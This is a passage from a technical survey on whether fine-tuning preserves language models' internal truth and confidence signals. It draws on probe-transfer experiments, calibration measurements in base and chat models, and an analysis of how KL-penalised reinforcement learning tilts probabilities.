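Here $\phi'$ is the hidden state from which the model sampled $y$, $\phi$ is the hidden state at the other position, $\pi$ is the vector of probabilities at the sampled position, and $e_y$ is a vector with 1 for token $y$ and 0 elsewhere. If the reward and the dot product are both positive, the logit of $y$ rises more than any other, whatever the context. Since the model mostly samples tokens that already have high probability, this tends to make its predictions more confident.

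The dot products tend to be positive. Over 500 prompts, the average cosine similarity between final hidden states was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, and no pair had a negative similarity. The argument is less complete for tokens with negative rewards, which the same update makes less likely. Many RL methods score each response relative to the average for its prompt, so positive and negative updates will partly cancel.

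In experiments on Pythia-2.8B, the model's uncertainty about the first token of its response fell with every epoch of RL. The unembedding also approached its final values sooner than any other part of the network. Tomihari scaled every part's total change to 1, so this comparison shows when each part changed, not how much. Training only the unembedding for one epoch brought little reward, so most of the improvement required changes in the layers below.

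The norm of the unembedding stayed almost constant during RL, so the model did not become more confident by scaling up the whole matrix, although changes to individual rows could still have contributed. Tomihari did not swap unembeddings between the models. That swap would be a four-cell test with the cut after the last layer, and it would show how much of the rise in confidence came from the unembedding and how much from the layers before it.

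### Hybrids as states neither model visits

The standing objection to all these swaps is that the hybrid's late layers receive hidden states unlike those they learned to process, so its output may reflect the mismatch more than either model. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that several common interventions push hidden states outside their normal range. They call the deviation harmless if it lies in directions that later layers ignore, and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways that ordinary inputs never use, because the model can then produce the expected answer by the wrong mechanism.

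The four-cell test partly avoids this problem by transferring complete hidden states, which occur naturally in the model they come from. These states may still differ from the inputs the receiving layers normally get.

Mismatch could even produce Zhou's main result. Suppose it gave both hybrids a margin of zero between the two tokens. The late effect after the base state would then equal the base model's lead for its own token, and the late effect after the fine-tuned state would equal the fine-tuned model's lead for its own. Leads of 0.759 and 2.439 logits, respectively, would reproduce the averages exactly. The interaction would then show only that the fine-tuned model has a larger lead than the base model where their predictions differ.

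The hybrids' token choices count against the simplest version of this explanation. The hybrid with fine-tuned early layers kept the fine-tuned model's top token in 47% of cases, which would be unlikely if it were badly disrupted. But the hybrid with base early layers chose a token that was neither model's top choice in about a quarter of cases, which suggests some disruption. Reporting the two hybrids' margins separately would help to show how much.

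Zhou replies that feeding a model's own hidden states back into it reproduced its logits exactly, which rules out a fault in the procedure. A control that scrambled the hidden-state dimensions had an effect only 0.31 times as large, so the size of the disturbance cannot explain the whole interaction. Zhou also limits the claim to how late changes respond to different inputs at one token, and does not treat the hybrids as working models.

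Measuring how far a hybrid's hidden states lie from natural ones would not be enough to tell whether it succeeds through the wrong mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models, so they knew which interventions succeeded through those pathways. On a task about gendered pronouns, distance to the nearest natural state identified these false successes worse than chance, with an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.40 in most tests and never above 0.46.

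A better test kept later neurons within their normal ranges and checked whether the answer stayed the same. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on activity outside those ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on one task with one method, which searched for an effective direction after the experimenters had excluded the obvious ones. The test can miss pathways in which each neuron stays within its normal range but the combination of their activity is unusual.

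Liu and Chen intervened within single models, so their low rates for GPT-2 and Pythia do not apply to hybrids of two models. But their test could be run on a four-cell hybrid by limiting each late neuron to its range in the model it came from.

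## Whether truth and confidence signals survive fine-tuning

Researchers can test directly whether fine-tuning preserves a particular signal by training a linear probe for it on the hidden states of either the base or the fine-tuned model, then applying the probe to the other. CKA cannot replace this test because it can stay near 1 even when a low-variance signal disappears. There is good direct evidence that the signal for plain truth and falsehood largely survives. The evidence for graded confidence is thinner, partly because several of the relevant studies examined only fine-tuned models.

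### Testing one model's probe on the other

To build a probe for truth, an experimenter runs statements known to be true or false through a model and keeps one hidden state $h$ per statement from a chosen layer. Training then finds weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that make

$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma(w\cdot h+b), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

high for the true statements and low for the false ones. The experimenter tests the probe on statements about a different subject, so that it cannot succeed by memorising facts about cities, for example.

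Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version requires three accuracies: the base model's probe tested on the base model, the same probe tested on the fine-tuned model, and a probe trained and tested on the fine-tuned model. If only the fine-tuned model's own probe works on that model, the signal has moved to a new direction. If neither probe works, a linear classifier can no longer read the signal at that layer. If both work, the original direction still carries the signal.

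A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so a useful second test is to steer the model along the probe's direction and check whether its answers change.

### Truth directions in Llama and Mistral

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, ran both tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They compared each base model with its instruction-tuned version and with a version trained only with SFT. The statements were short and unambiguous, such as "The city of Paris is in France". Each prompt gave four labelled examples, two true and two false, then a new statement for the model to label "TRUE" or "FALSE".

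They took the hidden state of the prompt's last token at the layer where an earlier experiment had found the strongest truth signal. As the probe's weights, they used a truth direction, which is the average hidden state for true statements minus the average for false ones. They trained each probe on five datasets and tested it on a sixth. The table shows the accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Test statements | Base probe on base model | Instruct probe on Instruct model | Base probe on Instruct model |
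|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish–English translations | 97.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors | 92.7% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Animal classes | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| General facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% |

Replacing the Instruct model's own probe with the base model's probe changed accuracy by between −2.3 and +3.8 points, and the base probe was more accurate on three of the six datasets. For the SFT version, the changes ranged from −0.4 to +2.2 points. Results were similar for the Mistral models.

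A truth direction can survive fine-tuning even if how well it separates true statements from false ones changes. On statements about cities, the base model's probe reached 81% accuracy on the base model and 96% on the Instruct model. Fine-tuning seems to have made true and false statements about cities easier to tell apart along the base model's direction.

The steering results matched the probe results. Du and colleagues added the truth direction to the hidden states for false statements, subtracted it for true ones, and measured the resulting shift between "TRUE" and "FALSE" as a fraction of the largest possible shift. In the Instruct model, the base model's direction produced a fraction of 0.66 to 0.90, and the Instruct model's own direction produced 0.62 to 0.88. The later layers of the fine-tuned model therefore still respond to the direction the base model used. The refusal direction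 did change between the two models, so the method can detect a direction that moves.

The direction may partly encode the word the model is about to write, because the hidden state comes from the position just before the model writes "TRUE" or "FALSE". Such a direction would also transfer between models, and adding it would also flip the answers. A probe at the end of a statement, in a prompt that never asks for a verdict, would test the model's assessment more cleanly. Each comparison also used only one selected layer, so it does not show how similar the directions are at other layers.

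Du and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the base and chat versions of Llama 2 had similar steering directions for answering multiple-choice questions.

### Knowledge that transfers in one direction

The experiment that located the truth signal also compared where the two models keep factual knowledge. Du and colleagues ran a true statement and a false one that differed only in the subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They then repeated the false run with one hidden state replaced by its counterpart from the true run, and recorded

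$$\ln\frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})}$$

Repeating the replacement at every layer and token produced a map of where a single replacement changes the verdict. In both models, this happened at the subject tokens, the object tokens and the last token of the prompt. The maps for the base and Instruct versions of Llama correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets, one of which came from data used to train the SFT models.

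These correlations somewhat overstate the agreement. Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of the range to zero and put the rest on a scale from 0.1 to 1 before comparing the maps. On that scale, the largest difference at any place was between 0.2 and 0.5, depending on the dataset. The models use the same places, but some matter more in one model than in the other.

A further experiment moved hidden states between the models. States from the base model nearly always restored the "TRUE" verdict in the fine-tuned model, but states from the fine-tuned model often failed to restore it in the base model. Du and colleagues conclude that the old representations of knowledge still work after fine-tuning, but that fine-tuning also adds new ones. This limits what probe transfer can establish about credence. A probe trained on the base model may still detect the old signal in a chat model,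 but the chat model's answers may also depend on a newer signal that the probe was not trained to detect.

### Neurons that spread or sharpen the output

Du and colleagues also examined whether a small group of neurons, called entropy neurons, accounts for the chat models' different confidence. An entropy neuron is a unit of a feed-forward network that writes mostly along directions the unembedding maps to almost zero. Its output favours no token, but it makes the final hidden state longer. The final normalisation then scales the whole vector down, which shrinks every logit. If such neurons doubled the length of the hidden state, a lead of 2.94 logits would fall to 1.47, and in a two-way contest the leading token's probability would drop from 95% to 81%.

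Du and colleagues identified entropy neurons in the last layer by taking the quarter of neurons with the largest output weights, then choosing the ten whose effect was most even across the vocabulary. The base and fine-tuned models had largely the same ten, with very similar output weights. The researchers infer that entropy neurons cannot account for the difference in confidence.

The measurement doesn't fully support that inference, because it covered only the neurons' output weights and not how strongly the neurons fire. An entropy neuron with unchanged output weights could fire less often in the chat model, which would leave the logits larger and the model more confident. The result does make it unlikely that fine-tuning recruited a new set of entropy neurons. Swapping the neurons' activations between the two models would test whether the chat model uses the old set differently.

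### Sorting statements and grading them

Probe accuracy measures only how often the probe puts a statement on the correct side of 50%. If fine-tuning multiplied every truth score, $w\cdot h+b$, by 3.5, a probability of 70% would become 95%, as in the Canberra example, but every statement would stay on the same side of 50%, so accuracy would not change. The transfer results for Llama and Mistral are therefore compatible with a large increase in internal confidence.

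*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses probes to classify statements as true, false or neither, then maps the probes' scores to calibrated probabilities. The researchers fitted a probe at every layer of 12 instruction-tuned models and kept the layer with the lowest log loss, a measure that penalises confident mistakes heavily. These probes measure confidence only in fine-tuned models, so they don't show whether a score that meant 70% before fine-tuning still means 70% afterwards. Applying a base model's probe and probability mapping to the chat model, with both frozen, would test this.

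### Token probability and stated confidence in base and chat models

A probe measures confidence inside the network, whereas token probability and stated confidence come from the output. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured both in six instruction-tuned models and their base models, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They ran each instruction-tuned model with and without its chat template to separate the effect of training from that of the format.

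Besides reading the probabilities of the answer letters, they showed the model an answer, asked whether it was correct, and read the probability of the token "true". They also asked the model to state its confidence as a percentage. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over the six pairs.

| Measure | Base model | Instruction-tuned, no template | Instruction-tuned, with template |
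|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of answer letters | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.548 | 0.608 |

Most of the loss of calibration comes from fine-tuning, and the template adds a little more. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average even without the template, so forgotten facts don't explain the miscalibration. The effect varied widely between models. With the template, the expected calibration error (ECE) for answer letters rose from 0.057 to 0.109 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.062 to 0.421 in Gemma 3 4B.

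The base models' stated percentages were already badly calibrated, partly because the test asked about all four options in turn. Three quarters of the options were wrong, which penalizes any model that tends to give high numbers. Still, the poor calibration of a chat model's stated confidence is partly inherited from its base model.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then placed the same question and answer in a conversation, with the answer in either the model's own turn or the user's, and asked the instruction-tuned models how likely the answer was to be correct. Confidence was higher for answers in the model's own turn, by 0.16 on average for the probability of "true" and 0.18 for the stated percentage. Some of a chat model's confidence therefore depends on whose turn contains the answer, regardless of the evidence for it.

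*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers a theory of when to expect semantic calibration, which counts differently worded answers with the same meaning as one answer. According to the theory, next-token loss produces this calibration on familiar kinds of question, provided the model can predict the distribution of its answers from the question alone. This covers pretraining and SFT. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but doesn't rule it out. It also predicts that reasoning before answering can break calibration, because the model may be unable to predict its answers before working through the problem.

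The results for the six pairs are consistent with this theory but do not test it, because each of those chat models went through several kinds of training. Testing it would require checkpoints from after each stage, to see whether calibration survives SFT and fails later.

### An accuracy signal that stated confidence does not follow

Researchers can train probes to predict a graded quantity, such as how often a model answers a question correctly. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) had models answer each question 50 times and used the share of correct answers as the target. The probe's only input was the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. When the researchers grouped questions by accuracy, the probe's output at layer 21 of 28 in the base Qwen2.5-7B model had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy.

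A second probe predicted how confident the same model would say it was when asked. The probes explained up to 85% of the variance in stated confidence and up to 55% of the variance in accuracy. Their weight vectors were almost perpendicular at every layer, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. Miao and Ungar take this to mean that the model represents how likely it is to be right separately from how confident it will claim to be.

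Any two unrelated directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the low cosine shows only that the probes have little in common. The researchers also compared ten-dimensional subspaces for the two quantities, and these were about as far apart as random ones. But they got less consistent results with a simpler method, subtracting average hidden states. The directions for confidence and accuracy had a cosine similarity of up to 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and as low as −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem. The separation between the two signals seems to depend on the prompt and on the method used to extract the directions.

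Miao and Ungar also tested transfer from base to fine-tuned models. They prompted each base model to express high or low confidence on the same questions and averaged the differences in hidden states to get a steering vector. They added this vector at different strengths to the hidden states of the corresponding instruction-tuned model. The table shows average stated confidence.

| Instruction-tuned model | Strongest downward steering | No steering | Strongest upward steering |
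|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 88.4% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.4% | 87.8% | 95.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.6% | 63.2% | 90.2% |

The base model's vector still controls stated confidence after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning preserves the means of expressing confidence. Miao and Ungar suggest that chat models are overconfident because they fail to read out a confidence signal that they still have. However, the transferred vector controls stated confidence, which they report is nearly unrelated to the accuracy signal. Showing that the model's estimate of being right also survives would require moving the accuracy probe from the base model to the chat model in the same way.

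A model's accuracy signal can be used to correct its stated confidence. For each mathematics problem, a probe estimated the model's expected accuracy, and steering shifted the stated confidence to match. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral-7B.

### Uncertainty in reasoning models

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim that fine-tuning destroys internal uncertainty. The paper compares reasoning models with the checkpoints they started from, or with the closest related models available, on factual questions. It groups the models by training method: SFT followed by RL, RL alone, or SFT alone on a stronger model's outputs.

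Yao and colleagues first measured confidence by asking a model each question ten times and taking the share of answers that matched the most common one. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) together, the expected calibration error (ECE) of a GLM model with 32 billion parameters fell from 0.146 to 0.120. ECE rose from 0.114 to 0.156 in DeepMath-Zero, which had only RL, and from 0.110 to 0.183 in Qwen3-14B, which they class as having only SFT. Each comparison is with a base model, but there are too few models per recipe to separate the effect of the recipe from other differences between the models.

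To test whether the miscalibration extends to the hidden states, they trained probes on the hidden state of the question's last token to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They report that probe accuracy rose after SFT and RL together but fell sharply after either one alone, and conclude that the hidden states lost uncertainty information. The next table compares their probe accuracies with the share of TriviaQA questions that the same models answered correctly, which the paper reports elsewhere.

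| Reasoning model | Recipe | Probe accuracy, before → after | Answer accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1-32B | SFT and RL | 68.1% → 70.8% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | SFT and RL | 61.1% → 65.1% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| DeepMath-Zero | RL only | 54.5% → 34.4% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | RL only | 53.9% → 15.5% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | SFT only | 63.2% → 47.2% | 63.2% → 47.2% |

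Nine of the ten probe accuracies are identical to the answer accuracies, which is too many to be a plausible coincidence. If MiMo-7B-RL-Zero answers only 15.5% of questions correctly, a probe that always predicted "wrong" would be right about 84.5% of the time, so a trained probe should not score 15.5%. The paper appears to have printed answer accuracies in place of probe results, so it gives no usable evidence that uncertainty disappeared from the hidden states. Even with correct probe results, the Qwen3-32B comparison would be uninformative, because "before" and "after" are the same weights with reasoning switched off and on.

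Later work found a strong signal in models of this kind. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on Qwen3-14B and on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from Mistral's Ministral 3 family. The probe read the hidden state after the model finished reasoning and just before it answered. They trained it only on TriviaQA questions but also tested it on three other sets of factual questions.

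On Qwen3-14B, the probe's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.015 on TriviaQA, against 0.178 for the model's stated confidence. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 0.014 and 0.529. Across both models and all four datasets, the stated confidence had 5 to 38 times the probe's ECE. The probe was best calibrated at a relative depth of about 0.60 to 0.65 and did worse on unfamiliar questions when it read layers closer to the output.

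The signal mostly reflects which questions the model can answer. When Qwen3-14B gave both a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher only 65% of the time, where chance is 50%. The signal might therefore be read as confidence about a kind of question, with only a weak preference for one particular answer over another. On mathematics problems, the probe still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were no longer calibrated.

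Xi and colleagues did not probe the corresponding base models, so the signal may have been stronger or weaker before fine-tuning. Their result rules out a general loss of uncertainty information from the hidden states of reasoning models, but not a narrower loss, because they probed a position after the reasoning. A model could lack a good estimate at the end of the question, where Yao and colleagues placed their probes, and form one while it reasons.

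### Where in the network confidence is formed

*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) traced stated confidence to particular components of two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers needed a single, smoothly varying number to follow the rating through the network, so they subtracted the average logit of low ratings (such as 10 or 25) from that of high ratings (such as 75 or 90).

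The researchers took cases where the model had been confidently wrong and replaced its answer in the prompt with the correct one. In some of these cases, the model's confidence dropped sharply even though the answer was now right. The researchers used those cases, and a refined form of the edge attribution method described earlier for sentiment and translation tasks, to find the connections that raise confidence in wrong answers.

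Keeping only 3,000 of more than 500,000 connections reproduced over 85% of the effect in the best settings, and removing those 3,000 eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings. The components that mattered were mostly in the middle and late layers, and in Qwen almost entirely in layers 24 to 35 of 36. Several early components of Llama also scored highly, but disabling them one at a time had no effect.

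Adjusting only ten components improved calibration on the full set of questions. In Llama, replacing their outputs with fixed averages cut the ECE on one dataset from 0.570 to 0.018, though part of that gain may have come from making the ratings more uniform. A gentler adjustment left a higher ECE of 0.063 but gave a better Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, so it also improves when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

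Zhao, He and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning strengthened this mechanism, but they examined only the instruction-tuned models and left the comparison with base checkpoints to future work. They also searched for the mechanism only in cases where a correct answer lowered the model's confidence, which limits the result.

Token probability changes differently across the layers. *Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) used the logit lens to track calibration across layers on multiple-choice questions and reported a correction phase in the late layers. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) found the same pattern when three instruction-tuned models judged whether news articles were real or fake. In the 32-layer models, the answer emerged around layer 22. Confidence then rose above accuracy before the last layers lowered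 it. At the output, Llama-3-8B had an ECE of only 0.016 on one dataset.

The correction depended on the input. When the articles were rewritten in the style of other publications, accuracy fell towards chance or below it, but the models stayed about as confident. The final expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.23 to 0.35.

In these results, late layers raise the confidence a model states but lower the probability it gives an answer. Both can be true, because they concern different outputs at different positions in the text. Neither result directly shows what fine-tuning changed, since all five models were instruction-tuned. A base model might correct overconfidence more strongly in its late layers, with fine-tuning then weakening that correction, or it might never become overconfident in the middle layers. Running the same logit-lens analysis on each model's base would distinguish these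 possibilities, provided the lens is equally accurate for both models.

### How training methods change confidence during reasoning

A reasoning model produces many token probabilities before its answer, and training can make them informative at one point in the reasoning and misleading at another. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. One learned by SFT on correct solutions from a stronger model, another by RL with rewards for correct answers, and the third by on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and a stronger model supplies target probabilities for each token. All three started from a chat model, so the study compares later stages of training rather than a base model with its fine-tuned version.

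Their measure of confidence at a token is the average negative log-probability of the $k$ most likely candidates:

$$c=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{v\,\in\,\text{top }k}\ln p(v)$$

This number is larger when one candidate dominates, because the others then have very small probabilities. With two candidates, an even split gives 0.69 and a 95–5 split gives 1.52. The researchers tested how useful it was before, during and after the reasoning.

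| Model | Before: AUROC for solving the problem | After: accuracy by majority vote | After: vote among most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting chat model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| RL | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before reasoning, the distilled model's confidence best predicted which problems it would solve. After reasoning, only the RL model clearly benefited from discarding its less confident solutions. During reasoning on the hardest problems, the SFT model's confidence was the best signal. Stopping that model's least confident attempts early, which reduced token use to 30%, raised its accuracy on one mathematics competition from 18.8% to 26.9%.

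The RL model's AUROC of 0.320 before reasoning is well below chance, so high confidence tended to go with failure. Li, Du and colleagues describe the model as poor at judging difficulty in advance, but reversing the ranking would give 0.680, better than any other model in the table. Its confidence therefore did carry information about the outcome, but in the reverse direction. That information may have little to do with difficulty, because the measure before reasoning is only the model's confidence in its first word.

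The relation between confidence and correctness also changed over the course of a solution. In the RL model, correct and incorrect solutions had nearly the same confidence at first, then diverged once the model had settled on an approach. The distilled model became more confident in incorrect solutions than in correct ones towards the end. A study that measures token probability at only one position could therefore find that the same training improved calibration or harmed it, depending on the position. The evidence comes from one 7-billion-parameter model tested on mathematics, and two of the four benchmarks contain only 30 problems each.

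RL can also improve stated confidence if the reward asks for it. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to state a confidence $p$ with its answer and gave it a reward of $2p-p^2$ when the answer was right and $-p^2$ when it was wrong. If the answer has a chance $a$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$a(2p-p^2)-(1-a)p^2=2ap-p^2$$

which is highest at $p=a$. Unlike a reward for correctness alone, this one pays most for an honest number. The ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%.

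The new training did more than lower the model's confidence uniformly. On five sets of factual questions, the starting model gave 88.5% of its wrong answers with confidence above 0.5. Rescaling its confidence with a single temperature reduced that share to 69.4%, while the new training reduced it to 3.2%.

At the token where the model states its confidence, CKA between the starting and trained models stayed close to 1 at every layer, and the next-token probabilities changed mainly at that token. A logit lens showed that the trained model's late layers now favored low confidence numbers for doubtful answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that the training sharpened a confidence signal the model already had, though the high CKA scores alone do not establish this.

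The same researchers also trained a model to flag uncertain steps with a special marker while reasoning. The weight changes were similar in size and location to those from training for stated confidence, but CKA at the marker fell progressively through the late layers. Whether fine-tuning for uncertainty produced divergence in the late layers therefore depended on how the model had to express that uncertainty.

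## What late or distributed divergence would mean for credence

If a base model and its fine-tuned version share their hidden states until near the output, they might seem to share their credences too. The argument has three premises:

1. Up to some layer near the output, the two models have the same hidden states.
2. Those hidden states contain the model's credence.
3. The remaining layers only turn that credence into an answer.

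If all three hold, fine-tuning changed how the model expresses its credence and left the credence alone.

Guo and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence, and their results make the argument appealing. Besides the changes in the late layers, they found that the model's hidden states at the confidence token progressed more smoothly from low to high confidence after training. They consider this consistent with a change in how the late layers express an existing signal. But a smoother progression after training does not show that the signal existed beforehand, and each of the argument's premises also has problems.

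### Late layers may form the assessment

For recalled facts, it is plausible that late layers mostly express an assessment that already exists. Xi and colleagues got their best-calibrated probe readings at a relative depth of about 0.60 to 0.65. Calculation looks different, since Nepal and colleagues showed that Qwen2.5-7B needs layer 23 of 28, a relative depth of about 0.8, for its arithmetic. A model that is still calculating at that depth cannot yet have a settled credence in the result.

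Late layers also contain components that set confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found entropy neurons, which spread or sharpen the output, in the last layer of GPT-2 Small and a similar group in Llama 2 7B. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that disabling three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium changed the entropy of the predictions by a far larger percentage than it changed the loss.

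These neurons respond to the hidden state they receive, so they can adjust confidence differently for each prompt. If they lower confidence mainly on questions the model tends to get wrong, they contribute to the assessment, and counting them as expression only would be arbitrary.

### Similar states may differ where it matters

Researchers have found similar hidden states, not identical ones, and in the four-prompt example CKA stayed at 0.9999 after the truth signal had disappeared.

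Decoded predictions bear more directly on the question. In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared these predictions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and its Instruct version, partly filling a gap left by other logit-lens studies. They measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the models on MMLU questions, using only the probabilities of the four answer letters.

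When both models ended on the same answer, the divergence stayed small but the Instruct model's final confidence was inflated, a pattern Luo and colleagues call "confidence drift." When their answers differed, the divergence jumped at an intermediate layer that varied by question, a pattern Luo and colleagues call "process drift."

Confidence drift does not establish the argument from late divergence, because the divergence measure is not sensitive enough. A rise in confidence from 70% to 95% barely changes the measured divergence, so the middle layers could already contain much of the extra confidence. In early layers, the logit lens may produce uninformative predictions for both models, and these will agree. Sorting questions by the final answer also creates some of the contrast, because models that end on different answers must diverge somewhere.

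### A late difference may start early

Suppose an early layer of the fine-tuned model adds 0.1 to a feature, and the late layers multiply that feature by 20. The middle layers of the two models would look almost identical, but their answers would differ by 2 logits. The early change would explain a difference that becomes large only near the output. Zhou's four-cell test suggests that the effect of late layers commonly depends on earlier changes, since the fine-tuned late layers had about three times as much effect on fine-tuned hidden states as on base ones.

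### Why distributed divergence need not change credence

The opposite inference starts from a difference that builds up across many layers and concludes that fine-tuning must have altered the credence. Let $w$ be the direction of a truth signal and $s$ the difference between the two models' hidden states. The truth scores are then related by

$$w\cdot h^F = w\cdot h^B + w\cdot s$$

If $s$ is at right angles to $w$, the score stays the same however large $s$ is. A hidden state with 4,096 dimensions leaves 4,095 dimensions for such changes.

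Format, tone and persona could account for much of a distributed divergence. A chat model must keep track of whose turn it is, choose between a list and a paragraph, and maintain a consistent manner. Liu and colleagues found that the largest component of the hidden states at layer 12 of Llama-2-7B-Chat mostly affected template phrases. Truth probes trained on base models still work on their chat versions, so a model can change extensively while its truth direction stays stable.

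A change of style could still affect confidence indirectly. If $s$ is as long as the original hidden state and perpendicular to it, the total length grows by a factor of 1.41, and final normalisation shrinks the original part by the same factor. A lead of 2.94 logits falls to 2.08, which lowers the probability of the leading answer from 95% to 89%, even though its truth score before normalisation is unchanged.

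Persona is harder to separate from credence than format is. A base model continues text by any kind of author, while a chat model mostly speaks as one assistant. Smolin and Wilder (2026) note in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* that different philosophers have proposed assigning beliefs to the model itself, to a single conversation, or to the model in a particular persona. If beliefs belong to the persona, fine-tuning could change whose beliefs the model reports without changing the truth direction.

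### Two ways to raise the same answer

How deep a change lies is a separate question from whether anyone can undo it. Suppose a base model gives three answers probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a temperature $T$ before the softmax, which gives

$$p_i' \propto p_i^{1/T}$$

Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 therefore squares each probability before rescaling them to sum to one. Tilting instead adds a bonus $b_i$ to each answer's log-probability:

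$$p_i' \propto p_i\,e^{b_i}$$

The table compares halving the temperature with a bonus of one nat on the first answer.

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Odds, first to second | Odds, second to third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2 | 3 |
| Temperature halved | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 4 | 9 |
| One-nat bonus on first answer | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 5.4 | 3 |

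The top probabilities are almost equal, but undoing the two changes requires different knowledge. In the first case, doubling the temperature restores the base model's odds exactly, and anyone with a set of questions and correct answers can estimate that one number. In the second case, a temperature of about 2 returns the first answer to 0.60 but leaves the others at about 0.25 and 0.15. Restoring all three requires knowing which answer received the bonus and how large it was, and both may differ from question to question.

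A bonus can also change which answer is most probable. A one-nat bonus on the second answer would give probabilities of 0.40, 0.54 and 0.07. Temperature scaling can't reverse that, because it never changes the order of the answers.

Either change could happen at any depth. The next table gives simple ways to produce each one, ignoring the final normalisation.

| | Near the output | In the middle layers |
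|---|---|---|
| Halved temperature | Double the unembedding matrix | Double the signals that separate the answers, and let later layers pass them on |
| One-nat bonus | Add a vector that raises the first answer's logit by 1 | Add the same vector at layer 10, and let the residual stream carry it to the output |

A temperature change made in the middle of the network would be easy to undo at the output, while a bonus added in the last layer might be impossible to undo without the base model.

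### What KL-penalised training produces

Tilting is what reinforcement learning with a KL penalty produces if training reaches its optimum. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show this by rewriting the objective. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting model, $r(x)$ the reward for response $x$ and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Define

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

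where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Then for any model $\pi$,

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = -\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\ln Z$$

The last term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence from $\pi^*$ reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi=\pi^*$. The optimum is therefore the starting model with a bonus of $r(x)/\beta$ on each response. With $\beta=0.1$, an extra reward of 0.1 for the first answer gives the one-nat bonus in the example.

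Korbak and colleagues describe this as Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) also starts from an inference problem and derives the objective from it. The analogy is limited for credence because a reward need not be evidence about the world. For example, rewarding a model for sounding certain shifts its probabilities in the same way as rewarding it for being right.

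Even with a KL penalty, a reward for correctness can make a calibrated model overconfident. Suppose a calibrated base model cannot distinguish between many questions, and its three answers to them are right 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the three answers' average rewards are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With $\beta=0.1$, these become log-probability bonuses of 6, 3 and 1 nats, and the optimal policy gives the first answer a probability of 97%, although it is still right only 60% of the time.

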